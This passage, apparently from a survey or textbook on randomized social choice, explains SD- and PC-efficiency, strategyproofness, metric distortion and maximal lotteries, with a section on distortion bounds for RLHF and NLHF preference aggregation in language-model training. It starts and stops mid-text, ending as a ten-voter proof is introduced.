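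SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because if x Pareto-dominates y and a lottery gives y positive probability, moving that probability to x is an SD improvement for every voter. PC agrees with SD wherever SD ranks two lotteries, so any SD improvement is also a PC improvement. PC-efficiency therefore implies SD-efficiency, and by the same argument it implies PC1-efficiency.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced SD-efficiency in 2001 under the name "ordinal efficiency" (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016, *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*). They were studying how to assign objects such as houses to people who rank them. An SD improvement is an improvement under every set of utilities that fits the rankings, so the rankings alone are enough to show that the voters should switch. SD-efficiency is therefore a modest requirement, and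 a rule that fails it has a serious fault.

### Four voters and four alternatives

A profile with four voters shows how SD-efficiency differs from ex post efficiency.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, d | a, d, b, c | b, c, a, d | b, d, a, c |

No alternative Pareto-dominates another. Nobody ranks c first, for example, but voter 3 prefers it to a, and voter 1 prefers it to b and d. Every lottery is therefore ex post efficient, including the uniform one. Yet all four voters SD-prefer an even lottery over a and b to the uniform lottery. For voter 1, the sums are:

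| Chance that voter 1 gets | Uniform lottery | a or b, 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a or c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a, c or b | 3/4 | 1 |

None of her chances falls, and two rise. If u(x) is the utility she gets from x, the switch raises her expected utility by

¼ · [(u(a) − u(c)) + (u(b) − u(d))],

and both differences are positive. The other voters gain in the same way, since each of them ranks a and b first and third, in one order or the other, and c and d second and fourth. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) also compares the uniform lottery with an even lottery over a and b to separate the two criteria.

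The improvement requires moving probability from c and d together, because each move alone would hurt a voter. Moving c's probability to a would hurt voter 3, and moving it to b would hurt voter 1. Moving d's to a would hurt voter 4, and moving it to b would hurt voter 2. Testing for ex post efficiency doesn't reveal the improvement because the test covers only one exchange at a time.

Such a package needs at least four alternatives. An SD improvement cannot lower the probability of a voter's favourite or raise that of her last choice. Suppose there are only three alternatives. If one gains probability and the other two lose some, every voter must rank the first one top. If one loses probability and the other two gain some, every voter must rank the first one last. If one gains exactly what another loses, every voter must prefer the one that gains. In each case the original lottery gave probability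 to a Pareto-dominated alternative, so ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency coincide for three alternatives.

The next table compares the rules on the four-voter profile. In pairwise majority votes, a ties with b, c ties with d, and a and b each beat both c and d by two votes. The last column gives the four voters' average expected utility if each values her first to fourth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0.

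| Rule | a, b, c, d | SD-efficient here | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | any mixture of a and b | yes | 2 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | yes | 2 |
| Randomized Copeland rule | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 | no | 1.83 |
| Randomized Borda rule | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | no | 1.67 |
| Condorcet rule | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | no | 1.5 |

The Condorcet rule does worst because it uses a uniform lottery whenever there is no Condorcet winner, regardless of the ballots. Excluding Pareto-dominated alternatives from that lottery would not help, since no alternative here is Pareto-dominated. The randomized Copeland and Borda rules give c and d less probability, but any positive probability for both allows a unanimous improvement.

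The same inefficiency can arise without majority ties. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, give an example with three voters and six alternatives, whose rankings are a, x, b, y, c, z; b, z, c, x, a, y; and c, y, a, z, b, x. An even lottery over a, b and c gives each voter her first, third or fifth choice, while an even lottery over x, y and z gives her the second, fourth or sixth. The first lottery therefore SD-dominates the second, although again no alternative Pareto-dominates another. Every majority is 2 to 1, and a, b and c each beat all of x, y and z. The maximal lottery and random dictatorship return a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. The Condorcet rule gives all six alternatives 1/6, and the randomized Copeland rule gives x, y and z 1/15 each, so both are again inefficient.

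### SD-efficiency as maximal total utility

In Echenique and colleagues' formulation, a lottery is SD-efficient if and only if there are utilities, consistent with the voters' rankings, for which every alternative the lottery might select has the highest total utility. Bogomolnaia and Moulin conjectured an equivalence of this kind. McLennan proved it for the assignment of objects in 2002, Manea found a simpler proof in 2008, and Carroll extended it in 2010 to general collective decisions in which voters may be indifferent.

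One direction is immediate. If some lottery SD-dominated p, then for any utilities it would give every voter at least as much expected utility as p, and at least one voter more. Its total expected utility would be higher, so p could not maximize the total for any utilities.

For the converse, let p be an SD-efficient lottery. For each voter and each k, consider how much switching from p to another lottery changes her chance of getting one of her k best alternatives. A lottery that lowers none of these chances cannot raise any, since it would then SD-dominate p. So p maximises the sum of the changes among the lotteries that lower none. By linear programming duality, each change can be given a weight of at least 1 so that p maximises the weighted sum among all lotteries. If the weight for a voter's k best alternatives is used as the utility gap between her kth choice and the next one, the weighted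 sum equals total utility up to a constant, so p maximises total utility.

On the four-voter profile, utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give a and b a total of 8 each and c and d a total of 4 each. Every mixture of a and b is therefore SD-efficient. The theorem also identifies all the other efficient lotteries. For every voter, the utilities of a and b add up to more than those of c and d, so c and d cannot both have the highest total. So a lottery that gives both of them positive probability is never efficient. But c can tie with a and b:

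| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| **Voter 2** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Voter 3** | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| **Voter 4** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

So every lottery over a, b and c is SD-efficient, and by symmetry so is every lottery over a, b and d.

As this example illustrates, whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which alternatives it can return, since utilities that establish the efficiency of one lottery also establish it for every other lottery over the same alternatives. The example also shows that a fair compromise can be inefficient. Electing c for certain is efficient, as is electing d for certain, but tossing a coin between c and d is not, because all the voters would be better off with a coin toss between a and b.

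The equivalence implies that a rule that draws uniformly from the alternatives with the most Borda points is SD-efficient, because Borda points are utilities that fit the rankings. The randomized Borda rule isn't SD-efficient, because it can also select alternatives with fewer points. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah, 2017) lists the uniform draw from the Borda winners among the SD-efficient rules, along with a version of maximal lotteries.

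However, the utilities in the theorem need not be the voters' own. In the last table, voters 1 and 3 count for much more than voters 2 and 4, and c is nearly as good as their favourites. A lottery that is efficient because of such utilities may have a low total utility under the voters' true ones.

### Random dictatorship and ties

Random dictatorship is SD-efficient when rankings are strict. It gives all the probability to voters' favourites, and an SD improvement cannot lower the probability of any favourite. Since these probabilities add up to 1, none can rise either, so no improvement exists. Among the rules in the table, only random dictatorship is both strategyproof and SD-efficient.

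Random dictatorship loses this advantage if voters may rank alternatives equally. The usual extension is *random serial dictatorship*, which puts the voters in a random order. The first voter narrows the alternatives down to her favourites, the second narrows those down to her own favourites among them, and so on. In an example of Brandl and colleagues, voter 1 ranks a and c joint first and b and d joint last. Voter 2 has the opposite preferences. Voter 3 ranks a and d joint first, then b, then c, and voter 4 ranks b and c joint first, then a, then d. Random serial dictatorship gives a and b a probability of 7/24 each and c and d 5/24 each. An even lottery over a and b is exactly as good for voters 1 and 2. It is better for voters 3 and 4, who keep a 1/2 chance of a favourite and no longer risk their last choice.

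Under random serial dictatorship, every order of voters leads to an alternative that nobody can improve on without hurting someone, yet the average over all orders is inefficient, like the coin toss between c and d. Aziz and colleagues propose a rule that reduces the problem. Each voter controls an equal share of probability, which goes to her favourite alternative. If she has several favourites, it goes only to those that the other voters rank highest. This rule is not always SD-efficient, but whenever it is inefficient, random serial dictatorship is too.

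### Why maximal lotteries are PC-efficient

Maximal lotteries are PC-efficient, and therefore SD-efficient and ex post efficient, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. If a lottery q PC-dominated a maximal lottery p, and one outcome were drawn from each, every voter would be at least as likely to prefer q's outcome to p's as the reverse, and at least one voter would be more likely to. Averaged over all voters, this would give q a positive expected majority margin over p. No lottery has a positive expected margin over a maximal lottery, so no such q exists.

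Brandt and colleagues point out that ex post efficiency, like maximality and PC-efficiency, can be defined by comparing an outcome drawn from a lottery p with one drawn from another lottery q. Maximality considers a randomly drawn voter, and PC-efficiency considers each voter separately. A lottery p is ex post efficient if, for every q, the chance that all voters prefer q's outcome is no greater than the chance that they all prefer p's.

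A maximal lottery also provides utilities of the kind that the welfare theorem requires, at least on the four-voter profile. Let p be the even lottery over a and b, and let each voter's utility for an alternative be the probability that she ranks it above a draw from p minus the probability that she ranks it below. Voter 1's utilities are then 1/2 for a, 0 for c, −1/2 for b and −1 for d. Summing over voters gives each alternative's expected margin over p, which is 0 for a and b and −2 for c and d. Since p is maximal, no total can be above zero. In general, this method can give a voter equal utilities for two alternatives she ranks differently if both have zero probability in p, so other utilities may be needed to match the rankings strictly.

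### What PC-efficiency adds

Random dictatorship is SD-efficient but not PC-efficient. Brandt and colleagues show this with the five-voter profile from the first table of rules. Three voters rank a, b, c; one ranks b, a, c; and one ranks c, a, b. Random dictatorship therefore selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each.

Electing a for certain is better for the three voters who rank it first. The other two rank a second, and random dictatorship is as likely to give them their first choice as their last, so they are indifferent under PC. Therefore a PC-dominates random dictatorship's lottery. Because one of the two lotteries is a sure outcome, this is also a PC1 improvement, so random dictatorship fails PC1-efficiency as well.

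It is debatable whether this should count against random dictatorship. Suppose the voter who ranks b first, a second and c last values them at 1, t and 0. Her expected utility is 1/5 + 3t/5 under random dictatorship and t if the rule elects a, so switching from random dictatorship to a makes her worse off if t is below 1/2. An SD improvement never lowers a voter's expected utility. PC-efficiency is stronger than SD-efficiency because it counts more changes as improvements, including some that do.

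PC-efficiency is also harder to work with. The SD-efficient lotteries always form complete faces of the set of all lotteries, such as the lotteries over a, b and c in the four-voter example. Brandt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the set of PC-efficient lotteries is curved and cannot be divided into finitely many flat-sided pieces. Whether a lottery is PC-efficient can therefore depend on its exact probabilities.

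Brandt and colleagues also settle an open question by showing that repeated PC improvements need not lead to an efficient lottery. Their example has eight voters and five alternatives.

| Voter | Ranking | Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, d, c, a, e | 5 | b, d, e, c, a |
| 2 | a, e, c, b, d | 6 | a, e, d, c, b |
| 3 | d, c, a, b, e | 7 | b, e, d, c, a |
| 4 | e, c, a, b, d | 8 | a, d, e, c, b |

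From an even lottery over a and b, voters 3 and 4 gain by moving to c with certainty, and the other six are indifferent because c lies between a and b in their rankings. From c, voters 5 to 8 gain by moving to an even lottery over d and e, and the others are indifferent. From there, voters 1 and 2 gain by moving back to the even lottery over a and b, and no other voter prefers to stay. Brandt and colleagues prove that every sequence of PC improvements from the first lottery stays on this cycle, although it can take smaller steps.

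This profile does have efficient lotteries, such as the maximal lotteries, which select a with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3 and d otherwise. But voter 1 prefers the starting point, the even lottery over a and b, to all the maximal lotteries, so the group cannot move to any of them by unanimous consent. A rule that computes a maximal lottery directly avoids this problem, but a group that bargains from one improvement to the next may not.

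### What rankings leave out

None of these criteria depends on how strongly voters feel. Suppose 51 voters value x at 0.1 and y at 0, and 49 value x at 0 and y at 1. Electing x yields a total utility of 5.1, and electing y yields 49. The maximal lottery elects x for certain. This is PC-efficient, and so is every other lottery over x and y, because any change in the probabilities hurts one group. Random dictatorship elects y 49% of the time and yields an expected total of about 26.6.

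A rule that uses only rankings cannot correct this, because the 51 could equally be the voters with strong preferences. Researchers measure the worst possible loss by a rule's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable total utility to the rule's expected total utility. Without restrictions on utilities, distortion is unbounded, since the majority in the example could value x at 0.001 instead of 0.1.

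Giving every voter the same total utility to distribute among the alternatives helps only partly. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, report that under this assumption the best randomized rules have a distortion proportional to the square root of the number of alternatives. Condorcet-consistent rules still have unbounded distortion. Suppose that three voters each have a different favourite and all rank c second. Then c beats each favourite by 2 to 1, but its total utility is close to zero if the voters care almost only about their favourites.

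### Metric distortion

Bounded guarantees are possible if voters and alternatives are points in a common space and each voter prefers closer alternatives. The points may represent political positions, or homes and possible sites for a library. The *metric distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the expected total distance from the voters to the alternative it selects and the smallest total distance for any alternative. The rule uses only the rankings, not the distances.

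Let x and y be two kilometres apart. Suppose 51 voters live halfway between them and decide narrowly for x, and 49 live at y. The cost of x is 51 · 1 + 49 · 2 = 149, and the cost of y is 51, so electing x costs 2.92 times as much as necessary. The ratio cannot be much worse when x beats y. Let s voters prefer x to y, let r voters prefer y, and let D be the distance between x and y. Choosing x instead of y costs each of the r voters at most D more and the s voters nothing. Each of the s voters lives at least D/2 from y, since y is the farther of the two. The cost of y is therefore at least sD/2, and

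cost(x) / cost(y) ≤ 1 + rD / (sD/2) = 1 + 2r/s.

This is below 3 whenever x has a majority, so the social cost of a Condorcet winner is never more than three times the optimum. With two alternatives and a large electorate, the ratio in the example approaches 3 when x has a bare majority. A Condorcet-consistent rule must still elect x with certainty, so no such rule can guarantee a ratio clearly below 3.

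Charikar and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries have a metric distortion of exactly 3, even when there is no Condorcet winner. This is the best possible guarantee for rules that use only pairwise comparisons, but it holds only on average over the lottery's draw. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows that any alternative a maximal lottery can select has a total distance to the voters of at most about 8.12 times the minimum.

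Random dictatorship also has a metric distortion of 3, but it does badly in different cases. In the example with 51 and 49 voters, the expected total distance from the voters to its winner is only 1.98 times the minimum. Now suppose that 99 voters live at y and one voter, who narrowly prefers x, lives halfway between x and y. The maximal lottery elects y, which is optimal. Random dictatorship elects x with probability 1/100, which raises the expected total distance to 2.98 times the minimum because the total distance to y is so small.

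This suggests mixing the two kinds of rule. Charikar and colleagues show that the distortion of maximal lotteries comes close to 3 only if nearly half of the voters are tightly clustered around the best alternative, and a randomly drawn voter then has a good chance of belonging to the cluster. Their rule sometimes returns a maximal lottery and sometimes lets a random voter choose from the alternatives that do well enough in pairwise comparisons. It was the first to get distortion below 3 by a fixed amount. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* traces the progress since then and adds the two results for stable lotteries in the next table.

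| Rule | Metric distortion at most |
|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | 3 |
| Maximal lotteries mixed with a random voter's choice from a shortlist | 2.753 |
| Equal mixture of maximal lotteries and a rule based on vetoes (Frank; Ye, 2026) | 2.5 |
| Stable 2-lotteries | 2.333 |
| Stable lotteries of random size (Shah, 2026) | about 2.136 |
| Stable lotteries, general form | 2.1248 |

No randomized rule can guarantee less than 2.11264, so little room remains for improvement.

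Stable lotteries come from a variant of the game that defines maximal lotteries. The defender draws k alternatives independently from a lottery, the attacker names one, and a random voter picks her favourite of the k + 1. An equilibrium lottery for the defender is a stable k-lottery, and for k = 1 it is a maximal lottery. For k = 2, the rule depends on how often voters prefer each alternative to two others at once, which cannot be derived from pairwise comparisons. A rule with better welfare guarantees must therefore use more information than majority margins contain and must sometimes pass over a narrow Condorcet winner.

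### Noisy comparisons and language models

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies distortion when people choose between pairs of answers from a language model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training on such choices, fits one numerical reward to them and trains the model to maximise it. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) instead trains the model towards the equilibrium of a game whose payoff is how often people prefer one answer to another. With no other constraint, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery over the possible answers.

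Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that she chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Since people err more often when they care less, the errors contain information about strength of preference. If the 51 mild and 49 intense voters compare x and y in this way with β = 5, the mild voters choose x only 62% of the time, while the intense voters choose y more than 99% of the time. y wins 68% of all comparisons, so the maximal lottery elects it. The mild voters choose x consistently enough for it to win only when β exceeds about 39.

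The distortion of NLHF in this model is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

whatever the number of alternatives. The proof replaces the curve of the Bradley–Terry model with straight lines. Averaged over users, the rate at which x beats y, minus 1/2, is at most β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where U is average utility, L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. The NLHF lottery p wins at least half of its comparisons with the best alternative x*, so

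0 ≤ L·U(p) − ℓ·U(x*),

and U(x*) is at most L/ℓ times U(p). This ratio is the bound above.

No method can guarantee less if each user makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority gives a small value to every answer except that one. The groups are sized so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons with each other answer. The data therefore don't reveal which answer the minority values, although its average utility is L/ℓ times that of the others.

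RLHF has weaker guarantees. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that under idealised conditions its reward ranks answers by their Borda scores, which measure how often each answer beats a randomly drawn one. For large β, Gölz and colleagues place the worst-case distortion of this ranking between roughly β and β²/4. The next table gives the upper bounds for several values of β.

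| β | How often a user chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | RLHF without further constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The gap widens when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as both methods usually do in practice. NLHF keeps the same bound, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. For example, suppose most users value answer c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b, and nearly all the comparisons involve c. The minority chooses b over c almost every time, so b beats c slightly more often than a does and gets a higher reward. If the original model almost never produces c, training can do little more than shift probability between a and b, and RLHF shifts it to b, although a has a far higher average utility.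 If the pairs shown to users are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

All of this assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. If some users answer inconsistently because they are careless or rushed, the method treats their strong preferences as mild. As β grows, the comparisons turn into ordinary rankings, the information about strength of preference disappears, and the bound for NLHF grows without limit.

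The bounds also apply to the population as a whole, so a small group may fare much worse than average. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the NLHF guarantee to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the lottery depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. They then measured welfare on the ratings of people left out of training. For the worst-off group, the best fixed lottery was on average 1.28 times as good as the NLHF lottery, but only 1.08 times as good as the new method's lotteries. Both figures are small compared with the worst cases in the theorems, but choosing among four coffees is not a demanding test.

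## Why efficiency and strategyproofness conflict

With strict rankings, random dictatorship is both strategyproof and SD-efficient. But by the random dictatorship theorem, no other kind of rule is both strategyproof and ex post efficient. Random dictatorship also cannot elect a compromise that nobody ranks first.

Suppose four voters each have a different favourite and all rank x second. Random dictatorship elects each favourite with probability 1/4 and never elects x. If every voter values her favourite at 1, x at 0.9 and the rest at 0, this lottery gives each voter an expected utility of 0.25, while electing x would give each 0.9. The lottery is still SD-efficient, because the same ballots could come from voters who value x at only 0.1 and who would prefer the lottery to x. A designer who wants a strategyproof rule that sometimes elects x must therefore accept some inefficiency.

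### Less inefficiency means more dictatorship

In their paper on relaxed Condorcet-consistency, Brandt and colleagues measure how much inefficiency this takes. Let β be the highest probability that a rule ever gives to a Pareto-dominated alternative. One can split any strategyproof rule into a random dictatorship with weight γ and another strategyproof rule with weight 1 − γ. Taking γ as large as possible gives the size of the random dictatorship inside the rule. With m ≥ 3 alternatives,

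γ ≥ 1 − mβ.

With five alternatives, a strategyproof rule that never gives a dominated alternative more than 10% probability must put at least 50% of its weight on random dictatorship. Lowering the limit to 5% raises this minimum weight to 75%, and lowering it to 1% raises it to 95%.

The bound holds because any strategyproof rule with no random dictatorship component gives some dominated alternative a probability of at least 1/m in some profile, which is no better than choosing uniformly at random. For rules that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, one profile shows this. Suppose every voter ranks a first and b second, so that a dominates b. By Barberà's theorem, the rule is a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule.

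- If the point-voting rule contains no random dictatorship, first and second place earn the same points. No position earns more, so b gets at least the average probability, 1/m.
- Under the supporting-size rule, b loses one comparison and wins m − 2, all unanimously. A unanimous winner gets at least half of the 2/(m(m − 1)) at stake in each comparison. Adding up b's comparisons again gives at least 1/m.

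The general proof is longer because an asymmetric rule may favour different dominated alternatives in different profiles.

### The price of electing Condorcet winners

Let α be the probability that a strategyproof rule guarantees to a Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least four alternatives and five voters,

β ≥ α(m − 2)/(m − 1).

With five alternatives, β is at least three quarters of α. A rule that guarantees the Condorcet winner a 40% chance, the maximum possible, must therefore sometimes give a dominated alternative at least a 30% chance. A rule that guarantees 20% must sometimes give a dominated alternative at least 15%.

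The proof compares b, an alternative that every voter ranks second behind a, with x, a Condorcet winner that nobody ranks first and that narrowly beats every other alternative. With three voters and five alternatives, for example, one voter can rank only a above x, another only b and c, and the third only d.

A point-voting rule gives x no more probability than b, because no voter ranks x above second place. A supporting-size rule gives x some probability for each of its m − 1 narrow wins, and gives b at least as much for each of its m − 2 unanimous wins. So b's probability is at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) times x's, even though everyone prefers a to b.

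The next table applies the formulas that Brandt and colleagues give for four strategyproof rules to five alternatives and 101 voters.

| Rule | Guaranteed to a Condorcet winner (α) | Most for a dominated alternative (β) | Weight of random dictatorship (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform lottery | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Randomized Borda rule | 20.2% | 30% | 10% |
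| Randomized Copeland rule | 40% | 30% | 0% |

By this measure, the randomized Borda and Copeland rules are less efficient than the uniform lottery. If all voters rank the alternatives a, b, c, d, e, the randomized Copeland rule elects them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%.

Among rules that treat all voters and all alternatives alike, only mixtures of random dictatorship and the randomized Copeland rule reach the bound exactly. An equal mixture of the two guarantees the Condorcet winner a 20% chance of winning and never gives a dominated alternative more than 15%, so it is better than the uniform lottery. The bound fails with three alternatives because some voter must then rank the Condorcet winner first, so random dictatorship gives the Condorcet winner a positive probability without ever electing a dominated alternative.

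### Protecting only some voters

A rule that only has to be strategyproof for voters with certain utility functions can be more decisive and still efficient. One of Lederer's rules elects an alternative with certainty if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. It elects only voters' favourites, so it is SD-efficient.

The rule tempts voters to abandon their favourites. Suppose x is one first place short of certain victory. A voter values her favourite at 1, x at t and everything else at 0, and k other voters have favourites that are worthless to her. With n voters, honesty gives her 1/n + t(n − k − 1)/n, and ranking x first gives her t. The lie pays if

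t > 1/(k + 1).

For k = 1, voting honestly is safe for voters who value their second choice at most half as much as their favourite. But if there are 101 voters and the rule must elect any alternative ranked first by 60 of them, k is 41 and the threshold falls to 1/42.

Suppose a rule must also be strategyproof for voters whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at most 5% of the gap between their second and third. Lederer shows that if such a rule is ex post efficient, it cannot guarantee an alternative a winning probability more than ten percentage points above its share of first places.

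### Weak strategyproofness with strict rankings

In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) describe a large class of weakly SD-strategyproof rules. Each rule gives every alternative a score and elects it with probability proportional to that score. When a voter moves an alternative up one place, its score must not fall, and the scores of all alternatives other than the two that swap places must stay the same. The alternative that moves down may lose points only if the one that moves up gains some.

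Suppose all scores are positive. A voter can never raise her favourite's score or lower her last choice's score by lying. If the lie raises the total of all scores, her favourite becomes less likely. If it lowers the total, her last choice becomes more likely. If the total stays the same, then among the alternatives whose scores change, the one she truly ranks highest must lose probability. So a lie never gives her a lottery that she SD-prefers.

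One such rule elects each alternative with probability proportional to its number of first-place votes raised to a fixed power. If three alternatives have 60%, 30% and 10% of the first-place votes, squaring gives them probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%. With the fifth power, the leader wins 97% of the time. These rules only elect alternatives that some voter ranks first, so they are also SD-efficient.

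But the protection they offer can be almost worthless. Suppose 48 voters rank a first, 47 rank b first and 6 rank c first, and the rule uses the 20th power. One of the six ranks b second and a last. If she ranks b first instead, a's probability falls from 60% to 50%, and b's rises from 40% to 50%. Her lie also lowers c's probability, which was already below one in a hundred million billion. Because of this tiny loss, the lie doesn't violate weak SD-strategyproofness, although almost any voter in her position would gain from it.

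Weak strategyproofness also allows Condorcet-consistent rules that are nearly ex post efficient. One such rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks an alternative with probability proportional to the 20th power of its Copeland score. With five alternatives, a dominated alternative has at most three quarters of the Copeland score of the alternative that dominates it. The rule therefore picks the dominated alternative with probability below (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%.

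Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule is both Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient. They prove this for rules that always return a uniform lottery over some set of alternatives, if there are at least five alternatives and an odd number of at least five voters. They also prove that, with at least five alternatives, a weakly strategyproof rule cannot be ex post efficient if it treats all alternatives alike and depends only on majority margins. This second result does not assume Condorcet-consistency.

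### Ties make the conflict much worse

Even the weak forms of efficiency and strategyproofness conflict if voters may rank alternatives as tied. Brandl and colleagues prove that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is both SD-efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof.

Ties are natural in some applications. When a group assigns houses to its members, a person who cares only about her own house is indifferent between all assignments that give her the same one. Her strict ranking of the houses therefore becomes a ranking of assignments with many ties.

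Of the two properties, random serial dictatorship satisfies only weak SD-strategyproofness, and maximal lotteries satisfy only SD-efficiency. Serial dictatorship with a fixed order of voters satisfies both but treats voters unequally. It is unknown whether the theorem still holds for rules that treat alternatives unequally. The theorem's minimum numbers of voters and alternatives cannot be lowered, because random serial dictatorship has all the required properties when there are at most three alternatives, or at most three voters and five alternatives.

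The Condorcet rule also loses its weak strategyproofness once ties are possible. Suppose one voter ranks x and y joint first and z last, another ranks x, y, z, and a third ranks y, x, z. Then x and y tie, so the rule gives each alternative probability 1/3. If the first voter instead reports x, y, z, she makes x the Condorcet winner. She prefers this outcome because she likes x and y equally and no longer risks getting z.

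Rules that always return a uniform lottery over some set of alternatives do even worse. Brandt and Lederer show that when voters can rank alternatives as tied, and there are at least three voters and three alternatives, such a rule can be ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof only if the winner is always a favourite of one of the same one or two voters.

### How a computer found the proof

Brandl and colleagues first reduce the theorem to four voters and four alternatives. If a suitable rule existed for larger numbers, one could derive a rule for the smaller case by adding alternatives that everyone ranks tied for last and voters who are indifferent between all alternatives.

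The axioms then become conditions on the unknown probability of each alternative in each profile. The probabilities in a profile must be non-negative and add up to 1. Strategyproofness requires that no voter can get an SD-better lottery by lying. Efficiency is harder to express because a lottery has infinitely many possible improvements, but whether it is SD-efficient depends only on which alternatives it can return. It is therefore enough to require that at least one alternative has probability 0 in each minimal set of alternatives that cannot all have positive probability in an efficient lottery.

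There are 31,640,625 profiles of this size. Counting profiles that differ only in the names of voters and alternatives as one leaves 60,865, which was still too many. Brandl and colleagues therefore started from a profile in which random serial dictatorship is inefficient and added only profiles reachable from it by a short chain of small lies. They gave the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, and within minutes it found that these could not.

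Two of the profiles show how the conditions interact. Braces mark alternatives that a voter ranks equally.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | {a, b}, {c, d} | a, b, {c, d} |
| **Voter 2** | {c, d}, {a, b} | same as in A |
| **Voter 3** | {a, c}, d, b | same as in A |
| **Voter 4** | {b, d}, a, c | same as in A |

In profile A, swapping a with d and b with c gives the same four rankings, held by different voters. So a and d must have equal probabilities, and so must b and c. Voters 1 and 2 find an even lottery over a and d as good as an even lottery over b and c, while voters 3 and 4 find it better. An SD-efficient rule therefore cannot give both b and c positive probability, which leaves a and d with 1/2 each.

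Profile B differs from profile A only in voter 1's ballot. If the combined probability of a and b in B were above 1/2, voter 1 would gain in A by reporting her ballot from B, so it must be at most 1/2. But in B, where her true ranking is a, b, {c, d}, she can get a with probability 1/2 by reporting her ballot from A. To remove that incentive, the lottery in B must give a exactly 1/2 and b nothing. The proof continues in this way from profile to profile until the conditions contradict each other.

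The solver's result alone was hard to trust, because the solver or the program that wrote the conditions could have contained a mistake. Brandl and colleagues therefore extracted a set of 94 conditions on 47 profiles that contradict each other only when all 94 are included, and confirmed the contradiction with four different solvers. They then rewrote the argument as a proof of about 400 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Isabelle also verified the definitions and the reduction to four voters and four alternatives, so the result no longer depends on the solver or the original encoding.

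The human-readable version of this proof is 14 pages long and tedious to check. Brandt and Lederer later found one that uses only 13 profiles and takes less than two pages.

### PC-efficiency and PC-strategyproofness

Under PC, the conflict returns even with strict rankings. Brandt and colleagues prove in their paper on pairwise comparison preferences that, with at least four alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is both PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof. The theorem covers every electorate of three or more voters except those with four or six. Random dictatorship is PC-strategyproof but not PC-efficient, so it is not a counterexample.

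When the number of voters is even, the proof first shows that such a rule must elect any alternative that a majority ranks first. Suppose there are eight voters. One ranks a, b, c; one ranks a, c, b; three rank b, a, c; and three rank c, a, b. All eight rank any other alternatives below these three. By symmetry, b and c must have equal probabilities. If those probabilities were positive, electing a with certainty would be better for the first two voters and, under PC, equally good for the rest. The rule must therefore elect a with certainty, although only two of the eight voters rank it first.

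PC-strategyproofness extends this result to other profiles. If the three voters who rank b, a, c move a to the top one by one, a must remain the certain winner. Otherwise, a voter who truly ranks a first could gain by switching back to the old ballot. Similar steps show that a must win whenever these five voters rank it first, even if the other three rank it last. Brandt and colleagues then show that electing every majority favourite with certainty conflicts with PC-efficiency and PC-strategyproofness, even for rules that treat voters or alternatives unequally.

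With three alternatives, the extension of Potthoff's rule satisfies all the requirements. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without equal treatment of the alternatives.

### Rewarding every voter for taking part

*Strict PC-participation* requires that a voter who joins the electorate gets a lottery she strictly PC-prefers to the one without her, unless no lottery would be better for her. Random dictatorship satisfies this. But Brandt and colleagues show that with four or more alternatives, no PC-efficient rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike does. Their proof starts with ten voters:

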